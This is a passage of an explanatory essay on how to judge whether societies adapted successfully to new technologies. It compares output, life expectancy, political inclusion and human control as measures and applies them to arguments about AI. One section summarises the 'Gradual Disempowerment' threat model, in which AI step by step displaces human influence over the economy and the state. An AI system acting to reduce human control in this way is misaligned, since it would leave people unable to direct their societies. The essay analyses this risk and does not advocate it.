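# How to judge whether a society has adapted successfully to a new technology

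## Why the verdict on past adaptation depends on the measure

Societal adaptation to technology is the process by which a population changes its work, laws, institutions and habits as a new technology spreads. Historians and economists have studied it mainly through general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, which many industries use and other inventions build on. Many people who are calm about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the argument from past adaptation. They argue that societies coped with the disruption earlier technologies caused, so they will probably cope with AI too.

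In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, predicts that whole classes of jobs will go and that people will find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts half a dozen or so major general-purpose technologies in modern times and claims that each improved people's lives profoundly. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) has a longer list, which includes farming, iron, weapons, vaccines and computers. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) considers history a helpful guide to times that feel unprecedented.

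In a more careful version of this view, societies cope with a new technology if they do the work needed to adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did, and that people and organisations will keep control of it meanwhile. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect its harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including inequality. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that nobody can predict a powerful technology's social effects from its design, and that benefits will take hard work and painful choices.

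Critics mostly dispute that AI resembles earlier technologies. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposed opinions on AI risk, describes the standard objection that, although past technologies may have created more jobs than they destroyed, AI will break the pattern because it reaches further into mental work. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Altman that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or that takes the resources they need to survive or compete. Neither objection is about whether societies coped in the past. That is the argument's central factual claim, yet it is surprisingly hard to say what would make it false.

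The word "coped" doesn't specify what to measure, and people who say societies coped with past technologies use different measures. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn’t Panic About AI* uses jobs and real incomes. In its example, mechanical looms ruined the hand workers who became the Luddites, but cloth grew cheaper and the textile industry ended up employing far more people than before. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses rates of economic growth. *The Washington Times* asks whether "we will all be better off", which is a much stronger condition than a rise in the average. The economics paper *AI and the Economy* (2026) groups productivity, wealth and human welfare together, as though the three could only rise together. A country could have coped by all of these measures over the same decades, or by only one of them.

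Verdicts on the industrial revolution differ widely depending on the measure. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, treats it as a cautionary tale because, although average incomes eventually rose, living standards stagnated for many people for decades and working conditions got worse. Altman cites the same episode as evidence that people take up new tools "quickly". The two accounts lead to opposite expectations for AI, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since Altman is considering how jobs changed and the UN group is considering how people fared during the change.

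An invented country illustrates the same point without disputes over data. Its output per head grows by 1 per cent a year, doubling from 100 to 200 in seventy years, while its labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, falls from 60 to 25 per cent. Income from work per head therefore falls by one sixth, from 0.60 × 100 = 60 to 0.25 × 200 = 50. Life expectancy is five years below its starting level after thirty years but three years above it after seventy, and only a tenth of adults can vote throughout. After seventy years, the country has succeeded if judged by output or life expectancy, but failed if judged by income from work. Judged by life expectancy at year thirty, it had failed, and the share of adults who can vote shows no change at any point.

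### Outcome variable, transition and end date

A measure, or outcome variable, is the quantity or condition by which someone judges whether a society has adapted successfully to a technology. It is usable only if it specifies a population. The White House uses "Great Divergence" to mean the acceleration of growth in industrialising nations relative to the rest of the world, so a growth measure gives different results for the countries that pulled ahead and those they left behind. Average income has the same problem within a single country, since it can rise while most households' incomes do not.

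A transition is the period in which a widely used new technology changes how a society produces, governs and lives. It includes both the machines and society's responses to them, such as strikes, factory laws, schools and migration to towns, because those responses are the adaptation being judged.

The end date is the year at which a judge measures a transition's results. It need not be the year the transition finished, and technologies that kept changing for centuries have no such year. The choice of end date often determines the verdict. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, conceded in a February 2026 speech that new technologies often create winners and losers in the short run, but he found reassurance in the longer run. Altman takes a still later end date, imagining a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago marvelling at modern plenty. The farmer may well be right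 about modern life, but that has no bearing on whether the first two generations of a transition came through it in good shape, and a late end date leaves out everyone who died before it.

### Five candidate measures

People most often judge adaptation by output growth, whether or not they say so. They look at how fast output per head grows. Output per head is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for price changes and divided by population. People use this measure because a richer society can buy more of nearly everything else they want.

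Health and length of life show how people fare more directly than average income does. The usual measure is life expectancy at birth, the average number of years newborns would live if they faced a single year's death rates at every age. It includes every death, regardless of the person's income, so the rich cannot pull it up the way they pull up average income.

Political inclusion is the extent to which the people governed can vote, organise, compete for office and affect decisions. Institutional survival means that a state, constitution, office or organisation persists through a transition, in name or in function. A parliament can survive in name only, keeping its building and ceremonies while others make the decisions.

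Human control is the ability of people, alone or together, to set goals for their society and reliably achieve them. It differs from political inclusion because everyone in a country could have a vote even if the elected government no longer controlled what happened. In an October 2025 speech, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller listed changes in power relationships among the features of technological change that recur through history (Federal Reserve, 2025). Output and life expectancy are not designed to measure such changes.

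### Four requirements

With five measures to choose from, people can easily pick the one they prefer. Four requirements help to guide the choice, though no measure fully meets all of them.

The measure must capture something that people have reason to care about, for its own sake or as a dependable means to something else. The number of households with electricity or the share of firms using AI would fail this requirement, because it shows only how far a technology has spread. By that standard, any technology that spreads is a success, including one that makes its users miserable. Anyone who uses institutional survival as the measure also has to explain why it is good that a given office or state lasted.

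The measure must also be one that historians can estimate for past centuries. The UN group selected indicators for today's statistical offices and preferred those with agreed methods, regular publication and wide coverage of the world's population. Historians of the eighteenth century work from parish registers, wage books and tax lists, and for early farming they have little beyond bones and the remains of settlements. People surely care about satisfaction with life, but nobody surveyed spinners about it in the 1790s, so it cannot settle a dispute about that decade. Measures can meet this requirement to different degrees, since an estimate with a wide margin of error may leave a small change in doubt but still rule out a large one.

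A change in the measure also has to be due to the transition, but wars, harvests and epidemics during the same period can affect the measure too. The technology's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody observed the second. Comparing regions that adopted early with regions that adopted late helps, as does close attention to timing, though early adopters tend to differ from late ones in other ways.

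Even where the timing fits, it may be unclear what caused the gains. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. If they are right, some of the gains that followed earlier technologies were due to people who organised, passed laws and built sewers. This weakens the casual argument that societies will adapt to AI because they adapted to earlier technologies. If a good outcome depended on a reform movement, it is evidence about AI only to the extent that a comparable movement can form and win again.

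Last, the judge should choose the measure before seeing the results, partly because choosing afterwards makes it easier to support either verdict. If the five measures were independent and each was as likely to show failure as success, the chance that at least one would show success would be 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32, or about 97 per cent. The chance that at least one would show failure would be the same. Real measures are correlated, which lowers these chances, but the freedom to choose an end date as well raises them again.

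Nobody can meet the strict form of this requirement for the industrial revolution, because we already know how it turned out. Researchers can meet a weaker form by justifying a measure without referring to the outcome of a favoured case, then applying it to every transition under study and reporting all the results, including the awkward ones. The strict form is still largely possible for AI, since most of the results are not in. Anyone who expects societies to cope with AI could state now by which measure, for whom and by what year.

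### What the choice decides in the case of AI

Gradual disempowerment is the possible step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) to describe a danger that doesn't require machines to seize power suddenly. Firms, governments and individuals hand over work and decisions because AI performs better or costs less, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". People may stay well off but lose influence (relative disempowerment), or become unable to secure even basic needs (absolute disempowerment). The paper raises the objection that technological disruption has usually improved human welfare. It does not dispute this record, but argues that economies, states and cultures have served people because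 they could not run without people's participation, and that AI may remove that need.

If this is a real possibility, the choice of measure matters to more than historians. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with substantial growth and apparent prosperity, so the same society would be judged a success by output and a failure by human control. They argue from incentives and do not measure how far any such loss has gone. They also concede that it would be difficult to detect, because many of the systems in question have no outside reference point.

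Jedlička doubts that the process would run as described. He says the scenario shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history is full of people who resisted or redirected new technologies. He too argues from past adaptation, but he expects the capacity to organise and push back to carry over. Figures on jobs and real incomes, the evidence that *City Journal* relies on, could not confirm or refute his argument.

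The same question arises in official statistics. In 2025, at the request of member states, the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend indicators that complement GDP. In its May 2026 report, the group writes that AI could bring much faster productivity growth along with mass unemployment and new weapons. It concludes that judging AI's merit to society by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic". But the group does not want to discard GDP, and it credits growth with paying for health systems and schools and contributing indirectly to longer lives.

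## Output growth as the measure

Some economists make a much bolder claim for growth than the UN group does. In *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment*, Deirdre McCloskey (2024) estimates that real income per person (income adjusted for price changes) has risen by 3,000 per cent since 1800, to about thirty-one times its earlier level. She estimates that the average person in today's rich countries made and consumed about $3 worth of goods and services a day two centuries ago, compared with over $100 now at the same prices.

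Her other estimates run from sixteenfold, in *Modern Growth was a Factor of at Least Sixteen*, to about a hundredfold, in *The great enrichment* (2016). Part of the gap comes from how to value things nobody could buy in 1800, such as vitamin pills and jet travel. Over two centuries, sixteenfold growth averages 1.4 per cent a year and hundredfold growth 2.3 per cent. Even the lowest estimate is far too large to be the result of errors in the data.

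McCloskey also thinks that growth did far more for the poor than redistribution could have done. In her *Hay on Wye Talk 2016*, she estimates that sharing out the wealth of the rich would help the world's poor by one or two per cent, for one year. She attributes the growth to new ideas, and to the liberty and dignity of the people who tried them, rather than to investment or property rights. If she is right, the growth figures show what happened where people were free to experiment, so they are weaker evidence about adaptation in societies where people are not.

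### Compound growth and the case for patience

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a moral case for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) and summarises it in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019). Most changes make some people better off and others worse off, and it is hard to say how much each person's gain or loss should count. Cowen argues that this hardly matters in a case like Denmark, where life today is better for virtually everyone than it was in 1930. He concludes that we can endorse whatever takes a society from the poorer condition to the richer one, which in practice means sustained growth.

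Small differences in growth rates are enough, given time. Income that starts at Y and grows at a rate g reaches Y × (1 + g)^t after t years. Starting from 100, growth of 0.5 per cent and growth of 2 per cent give these results:

| Years | Income at 0.5% a year | Income at 2% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 122 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 128 | 269 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 165 | 724 | 4.4 |

In Cowen's example, if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's.

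The same arithmetic supports accepting an early loss in exchange for faster growth. Suppose a society could move from the slow path to the fast one by giving up a fifth of its income at the start. It would catch up with the slow path after about fifteen years, and after a century it would be 3.5 times as rich as it would have been on the slow path. Cowen holds that well-being does not matter less because it lies in the future, so for him the later gain easily outweighs the early loss.

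However, the people who bear the losses may not live to see the gains. In a reply published in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College accepts the arithmetic but asks why he should support policies that make his grandchildren even richer if they will be much richer than him anyway. He would rather trade some growth for a higher minimum wage and better-funded public colleges. Cowen answers that wise spending on education also raises growth, which narrows their disagreement but doesn't settle it. Kim's question is more pressing for an early industrial society because the people asked to wait were much poorer than Americans are today.

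Noah Smith, reviewing the book on his blog Noahpinion (2019), makes the different objection that most policies economists call pro-growth, such as tax cuts, raise output once without changing its long-run growth rate. A reform that lifts output by 5 per cent leaves it 5 per cent higher a century later, whereas one that raises annual growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent leaves it 63 per cent higher. Similarly, a machine that makes a one-off improvement produces rapid growth while firms are adopting it and none afterwards, so someone who looks only at the years of adoption could mistake a one-time rise in output for a permanently faster growth rate.

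Cowen treats absolute human rights as a limit on what a society may do to grow, so a transition that raised output by violating them would fail his test. He sees the possibility that progress will reverse as the weakest point in his argument. If that happened, no later gain would offset the early loss.

### What GDP counts and leaves out

Statisticians include only final goods and services in GDP, valued at market prices. For example, they count a loaf of bread but don't count the flour in it separately. They can calculate the total by adding household consumption, private investment, government spending on goods and services, changes in unsold stock, and exports minus imports.

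The measure originated in 1932, when the United States was in the Depression and had few figures on its own economy, and the Senate ordered a study of national income, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The economist Simon Kuznets ran the study and was responsible for the text of the resulting report, the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). He later extended the American series back to 1869, according to Econlib's *Simon Kuznets*, and economic historians have made estimates for Britain from 1700. This long coverage is one of the best reasons for using output as the measure, but the early figures are reconstructions, because nobody was calculating GDP at the time.

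Kuznets left unpaid family work and illegal trade, such as bootlegging, out of national income. Leaving out family work distorts comparisons across an industrial transition. When a family stops spinning its own yarn and buys factory cloth, the cloth counts toward national income although the yarn never did, so measured output rises by more than the quantity of things people have. Statisticians understate growth when they undervalue new goods. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP gives the example of free digital services, and expects much of their value to stay outside headline GDP even after the latest revision of the accounting rules.

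GDP also leaves out leisure and damage to the environment. Because it measures a yearly flow, it can rise while a country uses up its forests and mines. It also includes things that arguably do people no good. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* reproduces a 1937 passage in which Kuznets wanted estimates that subtracted all spending on armaments, which he considered a disservice. Defenders of growth usually list defence among the things that output pays for. They have a point when an army prevents a conquest, but the same sum spent on starting a war adds just as much to GDP.

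Cowen accepts much of this and proposes an amended measure, "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, household production and environmental amenities to the usual statistics. The Cato Institute's review of his book *Stubborn Attachments* points out that "Income Plus" would be a better name, since wealth is a stock and Cowen is describing a flow. Deciding how to weight the additions is harder. *Is GDP the right metric*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they matter less in the long run because output can keep compounding, while leisure must stop growing once it takes up all of people's time. That may be true over several centuries, but over the first fifty years of a transition, a change in the working day could easily matter more than a few per cent of output. To include that change, a historian would have to estimate the monetary value of an hour's rest in 1800.

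### Total output, output per head and median income

"Growth" can refer to total output or to output per person, and for most of history the difference mattered greatly. Eli Dourado, in another of the *Cato Unbound* replies, observes that before industrialisation, improvements in productivity led to larger populations but not usually to much more wealth per person. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it has absorbed any increase in the food supply.

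Suppose a kingdom of one million people produces 100 million bushels of grain a year, or 100 bushels each. Farmers adopt a better plough, and over the next 140 years output grows by 0.5 per cent a year to 200 million bushels. Better-fed families raise more children, so the population grows at the same rate and reaches two million. Output per head is still 100 bushels. The kingdom's adaptation to the plough therefore looks successful if judged by total output, but not if judged by output per head.

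Both figures are correct. The king can tax twice as much grain and feed twice as large an army, so total output is the better guide to a state's power. Anyone who thinks more lives are good in themselves, as Dourado does, has a second reason to count the plough as a success. But the typical subject is no better fed than her great-great-grandparents were, and people who say a society coped with a technology are usually making a claim about how typical people fared.

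Output per head can mislead too, because it is an average and can rise when only the richest gain. If five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the average is 40 and the median, the income of the person in the middle, is 30. If the richest person's income then doubles to 200, the average rises to 60 while the median stays at 30.

Long-run growth can be large enough to raise most people's incomes even if their share of the total falls. In Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, the economist Clark Nardinelli uses estimates in which British income per person doubled between 1760 and 1860. The poorest 65 per cent would have gained nothing only if their share of total income had halved. It fell from about 29 to about 25 per cent, so their average income rose by a factor of 2 × 25/29, or 1.72. Over a shorter period, with growth of only 10 per cent, the same group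 would be worse off if its share fell by a tenth, which is much more plausible than a fall of half. This is why historians still argue about Engels' pause, the early decades of British industrialisation when wages lagged behind output.

### Winners, losers and the Kaldor-Hicks test

Anyone who treats higher output per head as an improvement has to explain why one person's gain makes up for another's loss. The usual answer comes from two 1939 papers by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, a change passes their test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain. The repeal hurt landowners but helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should be compensated was a political question on which economists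 had no special authority.

Econlib has an example closer to technological change, in which a dam brings electricity to the towns but floods the valley's farms. Suppose the townspeople gain 100 a year after paying for the dam, and the farmers lose 40. The dam passes the test because the townspeople could give the farmers 40 and keep 60, whether or not they actually do.

Critics object that winners usually keep all their gains. *Harming Irreparably*, a critique of the test, argues that leading economists promoted financial liberalisation although they knew it would hurt many people, and that the harm often fell on the most vulnerable. Defenders can reply that if a society allows many such changes, most people will gain sooner or later. That reply is reasonable when losses are small and scattered, but it is much weaker for a worker whose only trade disappears when he is forty-five.

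The test can also contradict itself, as Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change increases the supply of one good and reduces that of another, the test can approve both the change and its reversal. This can happen if Ann values a yard of cloth at two loaves of bread and Ben values a loaf at two yards of cloth.

| | Ann has | Ben has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 cloth, 15 bread | 5 bread | 10 cloth, 20 bread |
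| After | 5 cloth | 15 cloth, 10 bread | 20 cloth, 10 bread |

Ann loses from the change and Ben gains. Ben could compensate her by giving her all 20 yards of cloth, which are worth 40 loaves to her, while her original bundle was worth 35. He would keep 10 loaves, twice what he started with, so the change passes the test. Reversing the change also passes. Ann would gain from the reversal, and she could compensate Ben by giving him all 20 loaves, which are worth 40 yards to him, while the bundle he would give up is worth 35. She would keep 10 yards of cloth, twice what she had after the change.

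Measured output can rise or fall after the same technological change, depending on which prices are used to calculate GDP. In one example, cloth costs twice as much as bread before the change, and at those prices total output rises from 40 to 50. Afterwards bread costs twice as much as cloth, and at the new prices output falls from 50 to 40. Feldman notes that such contradictions do not arise if relative prices stay the same, but new technologies often change them a great deal.

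The reversal requires the supply of something to fall, so it does not undermine the claim that a country with sixteen times as much of nearly everything could make everyone better off. But the country might not do so. Lozada shows in *CBA Generalized* that an increase in the total quantity of goods passes Kaldor's test even if everyone ends up worse off, because the test requires only that some other distribution of those goods would have been better for everyone.

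### Output as a means to other goods

Kuznets warned readers of the 1934 report against treating his figures as a measure of welfare. In passages collected in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, he rejects the inference that a 30 per cent fall in national income means a 30 per cent fall in welfare, or that a nation with twice the income of another is twice as well off. He wrote that such statements hold only with "a host of 'ifs'". According to the obituary *Simon Kuznets*, he still regarded national income estimates as indicators of changes in economic welfare, which is why he cared so much about what they included.

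Defenders of growth can accept that output is a means and still argue that it tracks most of what people want. In *Hooray for GDP!*, Nicholas Oulton (2012) rejects the standard objections to growth as a goal, including the claims that most people do not benefit from it and that it makes nobody happier. Writing for VoxEU, he shows that countries with higher household consumption per head tend to have longer lives, lower infant mortality and less inequality. He concedes that these correlations may not be causal, but finds a strong case that higher GDP per head improves health.

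Output is a sensible first thing to look at, but using it as the measure assumes that higher output improves people's lives. Most people benefit from higher output through their wages and through things like schools and clean water, which governments fund by taxing some of that output. However, owners may keep the gains, as they could if AI reduced the share of income that goes to workers, or a government may spend its revenue on palaces and wars.

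Oulton's comparison is also between countries, most of which were not in the middle of an industrial revolution. It can show that rich countries are healthier than poor ones without showing that health improves in the same decades as output. Wages, prices and living conditions all change at once during a transition. A historian has to measure directly how people lived in a particular place and period to find out whether the link held there.

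## Health and length of life as the measure

Death records are among the most direct evidence of how people lived, and they can reveal things that income figures miss. In *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure*, the economist Amartya Sen (1998) argues that death rates reflect many of the conditions that determine quality of life, including exposure to disease, health care and insurance, basic education, the orderliness of towns and access to medical knowledge in the countryside. He adds that they can expose inequalities such as bias against women. Underfeeding daughters doesn't change a family's income, but any resulting deaths will appear in the records.

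Nearly everyone values survival. People who disagree about religion and politics still try to keep their children alive, so judging a society by length of life does not impose an unusual idea of what is good. The measure also does not depend on prices. In the cloth and bread example, whether output rose or fell depended on which year's prices were used, but a death in 1750 counts the same as a death in 1850.

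The rich also have little effect on average length of life. If the richest 1 per cent receive a fifth of a country's income and their incomes double, average income rises by 20 per cent. If the same people live ten years longer, the average length of life rises by only about five weeks. Two countries can still have the same average when lifespans are much more unequal in one of them. The average is 60 both where everyone dies at 60 and where half the people die at 50 and half at 70.

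In *The Great Escape* (2013), the economist Angus Deaton treats longer life and higher income as two parts of the same escape from deprivation. In *Great escape death and deprivation*, his summary of the book for VoxEU, he notes that life expectancy in Scotland when he was born there in 1945 was lower than it was in India when he wrote. He thinks the world is better than it used to be, but that progress has suffered terrible interruptions and created large inequalities. When he wrote, national life expectancies still ranged from 30 years to more than 80.

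### How to calculate life expectancy

To calculate life expectancy at birth, a demographer converts one year's death rates at each age into chances of dying and applies those to an imaginary group of newborns. The resulting life table shows how many survive to each age and how many years they live in total. The simplified table below follows 1,000 newborns in an invented poor society. It assumes that deaths in each age group happen, on average, halfway through it, and that nobody lives past 80.

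| Age | Alive at start | Chance of dying | Deaths | Years lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 900 |
| 1–5 | 800 | 12.5% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 5–20 | 700 | 10% | 70 | 9,975 |
| 20–50 | 630 | 33.3% | 210 | 15,750 |
| 50–80 | 420 | 100% | 420 | 6,300 |

In the first row, 800 infants live the whole year and 200 live half of it, which makes 900 years. The last column adds up to 35,925 years, so life expectancy at birth is 35,925 ÷ 1,000, or 35.9 years. Those who reach 20 live another 35 years on average, to the age of 55, so 36 is not a typical age at death.

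Infant deaths have a large effect on life expectancy because each one removes many years of life. If the chance of dying in the first year fell from 20 to 10 per cent, life expectancy would rise by 4.4 years. If everyone who reached 50 lived five years longer instead, it would rise by only 2.1 years. In a rich country where four infants in 1,000 die, halving infant deaths would add only about two months to life expectancy. *Global divergence in critical income for adult and childhood survival* attributes much of the twentieth-century rise in global life expectancy, about 90 days per year, to falling deaths among children.

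Life expectancy can mislead anyone who wants to know what a transition did to workers. Suppose that the chance of dying in infancy falls from 20 to 15 per cent, factory work raises the chance of dying between the ages of 20 and 50 from 33.3 to 40 per cent, and life expectancy still rises from 35.9 to 36.8 years. Historians therefore need the death rates for each age as well as life expectancy.

Life expectancy is calculated from a single year's death rates, so an epidemic can lower it sharply for a year or two. This sensitivity helps date a change, but it also makes a single bad year a poor end date for a comparison.

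### Heights and skeletons

For populations without death records, historians often use adult height to measure health. Height depends partly on how much people ate as children and how much of that food their bodies used to fight disease and do physical work. Genes explain much of the difference between individuals, but they change too slowly to explain why a settled population becomes several centimetres shorter within two generations. Historians group the measurements by year of birth, because a soldier's height in 1830 mainly reflects conditions in his childhood.

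The main difficulty with height records is that the people measured may not represent the population. Many of the surviving records come from armies, which often rejected short men and seldom measured women. Where soldiers were volunteers, the sample also changed with the job market. Suppose labourers average 165 centimetres and clerks 170, and an army recruits equal numbers of each, so its recruits average 167.5. If better civilian jobs then attract clerks away until four-fifths of recruits are labourers, the average falls to 166. An improvement in people's prospects has lowered the average height of recruits, although neither group's height has changed.

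Skeletons provide evidence from much earlier periods. The length of the thigh bone gives an estimate of height, and defects in tooth enamel show that illness or hunger interrupted a child's growth. Archaeologists can estimate a child's age at death fairly accurately from the teeth, but their estimates for older adults are much rougher. The skeletons in a cemetery may also not represent the whole community, because infants' bones decay quickly and some communities buried infants, poor people or outsiders elsewhere.

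Even a complete cemetery can give the wrong impression of how long people lived. In a hypothetical village with ten births a year, where two babies die almost immediately and the other eight live to 50, the average age at death is 40. If births double, the villagers bury four infants a year, but for the next fifty years they still bury only eight adults a year. The average age at death drops to 33, although nobody's chance of dying has changed. This complicates any comparison of early farmers with the foragers before them, because farming populations tended to grow faster.

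Signs of disease on bones are also ambiguous. Bone takes time to react to an illness, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived the illness for years, and an unmarked one to someone who died within days. Evidence from heights and bones is most convincing when it shows a large change and is consistent with other evidence.

### The Preston curve

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per head at several dates. On this graph, now called the Preston curve, people in richer countries live longer, but the benefit of extra income shrinks as income rises. The curve rises steeply up to about $10,000 a head, in 2005 dollars, and then flattens, according to the Independent Institute's review of *The Great Escape*. *The role of alcohol control policy on the level of alcohol consumption* reports the same pattern in ten South-East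 Asian countries. An extra $1,000 a head went with 2.8 more years of life when countries were in the low-income group, and about half a year when they were in the next group up.

The whole curve also moves upward over time, so a country with a given real income has a longer life expectancy than a country with the same income had decades earlier. Suppose a country's life expectancy rises from 45 to 62 while its income doubles. If countries with twice its original income had a life expectancy of 52 at the start, seven years of the gain match a movement along the old curve, and the other ten come from the upward shift. Preston estimated that between 75 and 90 per cent of the growth in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s was due to causes other than countries' own income. He thought medical progress caused much of that growth.

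*Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022), which covers the past 150 years, supports him. Life expectancy kept rising between 1920 and 1970, although average incomes stagnated or fell in many countries for part of that time. The paper attributes the continued improvement partly to advances in medical knowledge, though it also gives weight to economic growth and public health provision.

Neither part of the calculation proves what caused what. Healthier people can work and earn more, so some of the slope may be an effect of health on income. Education may also explain some of it, as Lutz and Kebede (2018) argue in *Education and Health*. They point out that Preston was cautious about calling the relationship causal, and that in his later work a rise of ten percentage points in literacy was associated with about two more years of life. The upward shift also depends partly on income, since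 rich countries paid for much of the medical research that other countries later used.

### Whether the link still holds in rich countries

Among rich countries, the link between income and length of life has looked weak for decades. The Socialist Health Association's *Income and health* claimed that health was strongly related to living standards only in countries below about $5,000 a head, in 1985 dollars. Deaton observed in a VoxEU article that slower growth in rich countries had not slowed the fall in their death rates, because new drugs and knowledge spread quickly among them.

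The clearest recent case of incomes rising without longer lives is the United States. *The U.S. Mortality Crisis as a Preston Curve Reversal* (Khanna, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares income per head and life expectancy across the American states from 1980 to 2019. Until 2010 the states grew richer and their people lived longer. From 2010 to 2019 incomes kept rising, but life expectancy stagnated or fell, and the gap between richer and poorer states widened. This happened among women and men, and among black and white Americans, but was most severe among people below old age.

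Because the 2008 recession had depressed incomes in 2010, Khanna and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from 2006 and got similar results. They also used the 2010 relationships between length of life and income, college education, wealth and health insurance to predict how long Americans would live in 2019. The change in each measure predicted longer lives than Americans actually had. The paper does not identify the cause, but it suggests that the country became worse at turning its resources into longer lives.

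Brown University's *Avoidable deaths are on the rise in the U.S* (2025) reports on a study of deaths that prevention or timely treatment could have averted. Between 2009 and 2021, these deaths became more common in the United States but, for most of that time, less common in the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. CIDRAP's *National scandal US excess deaths rose even after pandemic* reports that more than 1.5 million US deaths in 2022 and 2023 would not have happened if American death rates had matched those of similar countries.

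PRB's *Progress stalled what if improving life expectancy isn't guaranteed* points out that life expectancy in Japan and South Korea has kept rising from an already high level, so biology is unlikely to be the obstacle in the United States. The American figures show that a rich country with modern medicine can have almost a decade of economic growth without its people living longer, so output is not a reliable substitute for life expectancy even there. Given the gains in Japan and South Korea, the figures don't show that growth is no longer compatible with longer lives.

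Inequality within a country matters too. *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* divides Swedes into twenty income groups and finds that extra income makes little difference to life expectancy near the top. But life expectancy at 40 rose over time in the high-income groups without a matching rise in income, especially among men, which suggests that better medicine or healthier habits helped the well-off most.

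### The attribution problem

Life expectancy can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the technology being judged. Average life expectancy in OECD countries had recovered to 81.1 years by 2023, but in 13 of them it was still below its level before the COVID-19 pandemic. That loss is not evidence that those countries adapted badly to a new technology. Similarly, a later advance in sanitation or medicine can make an earlier industrial transition look successful.

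Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 40 when it starts to industrialise. Sixty years later it is 38, because families have crowded into towns without drains. After another sixty years, with sewers, clean water and vaccines, it is 60. Someone who compares the first year with the last would credit industry with twenty extra years of life. But if a rural neighbour that adopted the same health measures went from 40 to 58 over the same period, someone who compares the two countries would credit industry with only two of those years.

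Two years may be too few. Factories may have made the pipes and pumps, and taxes on industry may have paid for them. The neighbour may also have borrowed knowledge that only industrial societies were rich enough to produce. Deaton notes that poor countries have reached good levels of health at much lower incomes than today's rich countries needed in the past. That shows people can live long lives without a high income once the knowledge exists, but not whether anyone would have discovered that knowledge without industrial growth.

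A transition includes society's responses to a technology, so a sewer that a town builds because its factories attracted many new residents counts as part of the adaptation, but a vaccine that foreign doctors develop for unrelated reasons does not.

Disasters unrelated to a technology can also distort this measure. HIV/AIDS wiped out gains in life expectancy that the worst-affected African countries had made between 1950 and 1990, whatever technologies they had adopted. China's life expectancy jumped after 1960 largely because a famine that killed perhaps 30 million people had ended, so a comparison that starts in 1960 counts recovery from the famine as progress.

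Researchers can remove some of these influences by comparing a country with others at the same date. *Global Disparities in Premature Mortality* estimates a separate Preston curve for every year from 1950 to 2019, using rates of early death in 169 countries. Comparing a country with that year's curve shows how many years it is ahead of or behind the usual level for its income. A country that only kept up with the rising curve would get no credit for medical progress that everyone shared.

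For earlier transitions, historians can also look at causes of death. If deaths from waterborne disease fell soon after a town got clean water, while other deaths did not, the water is a better explanation for the drop than factory wages.

### Long lives without freedom

People can live long lives without being free. A dictatorship could provide vaccines and good hospitals while jailing its critics, and a slave owner might keep his workers healthy because replacing them was expensive. Anyone who judged only by life expectancy would have to call both arrangements successful.

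Sen replies that length of life is one capability among several. By a capability he means something a person is really able to do or be, such as to read, to move about freely or to take part in public decisions. On this view, a long life under a dictatorship is still a gain, but it does not make up for the lost freedom. Survival has a special place because a person must be alive to have any other capability. Very short lives are therefore strong evidence that a society has failed its people, but long lives are much weaker evidence that it has served them well.

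Good health is also distinct from long life. In OECD countries, women live longer than men but spend more years in poor health after 60, 6.3 compared with 5.0 for men. Historians can rarely estimate such figures for the eighteenth century. Freedom is easier to trace, since laws, electoral rolls and court records often show who could vote, organise or challenge the people in power.

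## Political inclusion as the measure

People who can vote and organise can influence who gains from a technology, so political inclusion may improve other results as well as being good in itself. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make this case in *Power and Progress* (2023), which covers a thousand years of technological change. They reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that wages rise whenever new machines raise productivity.

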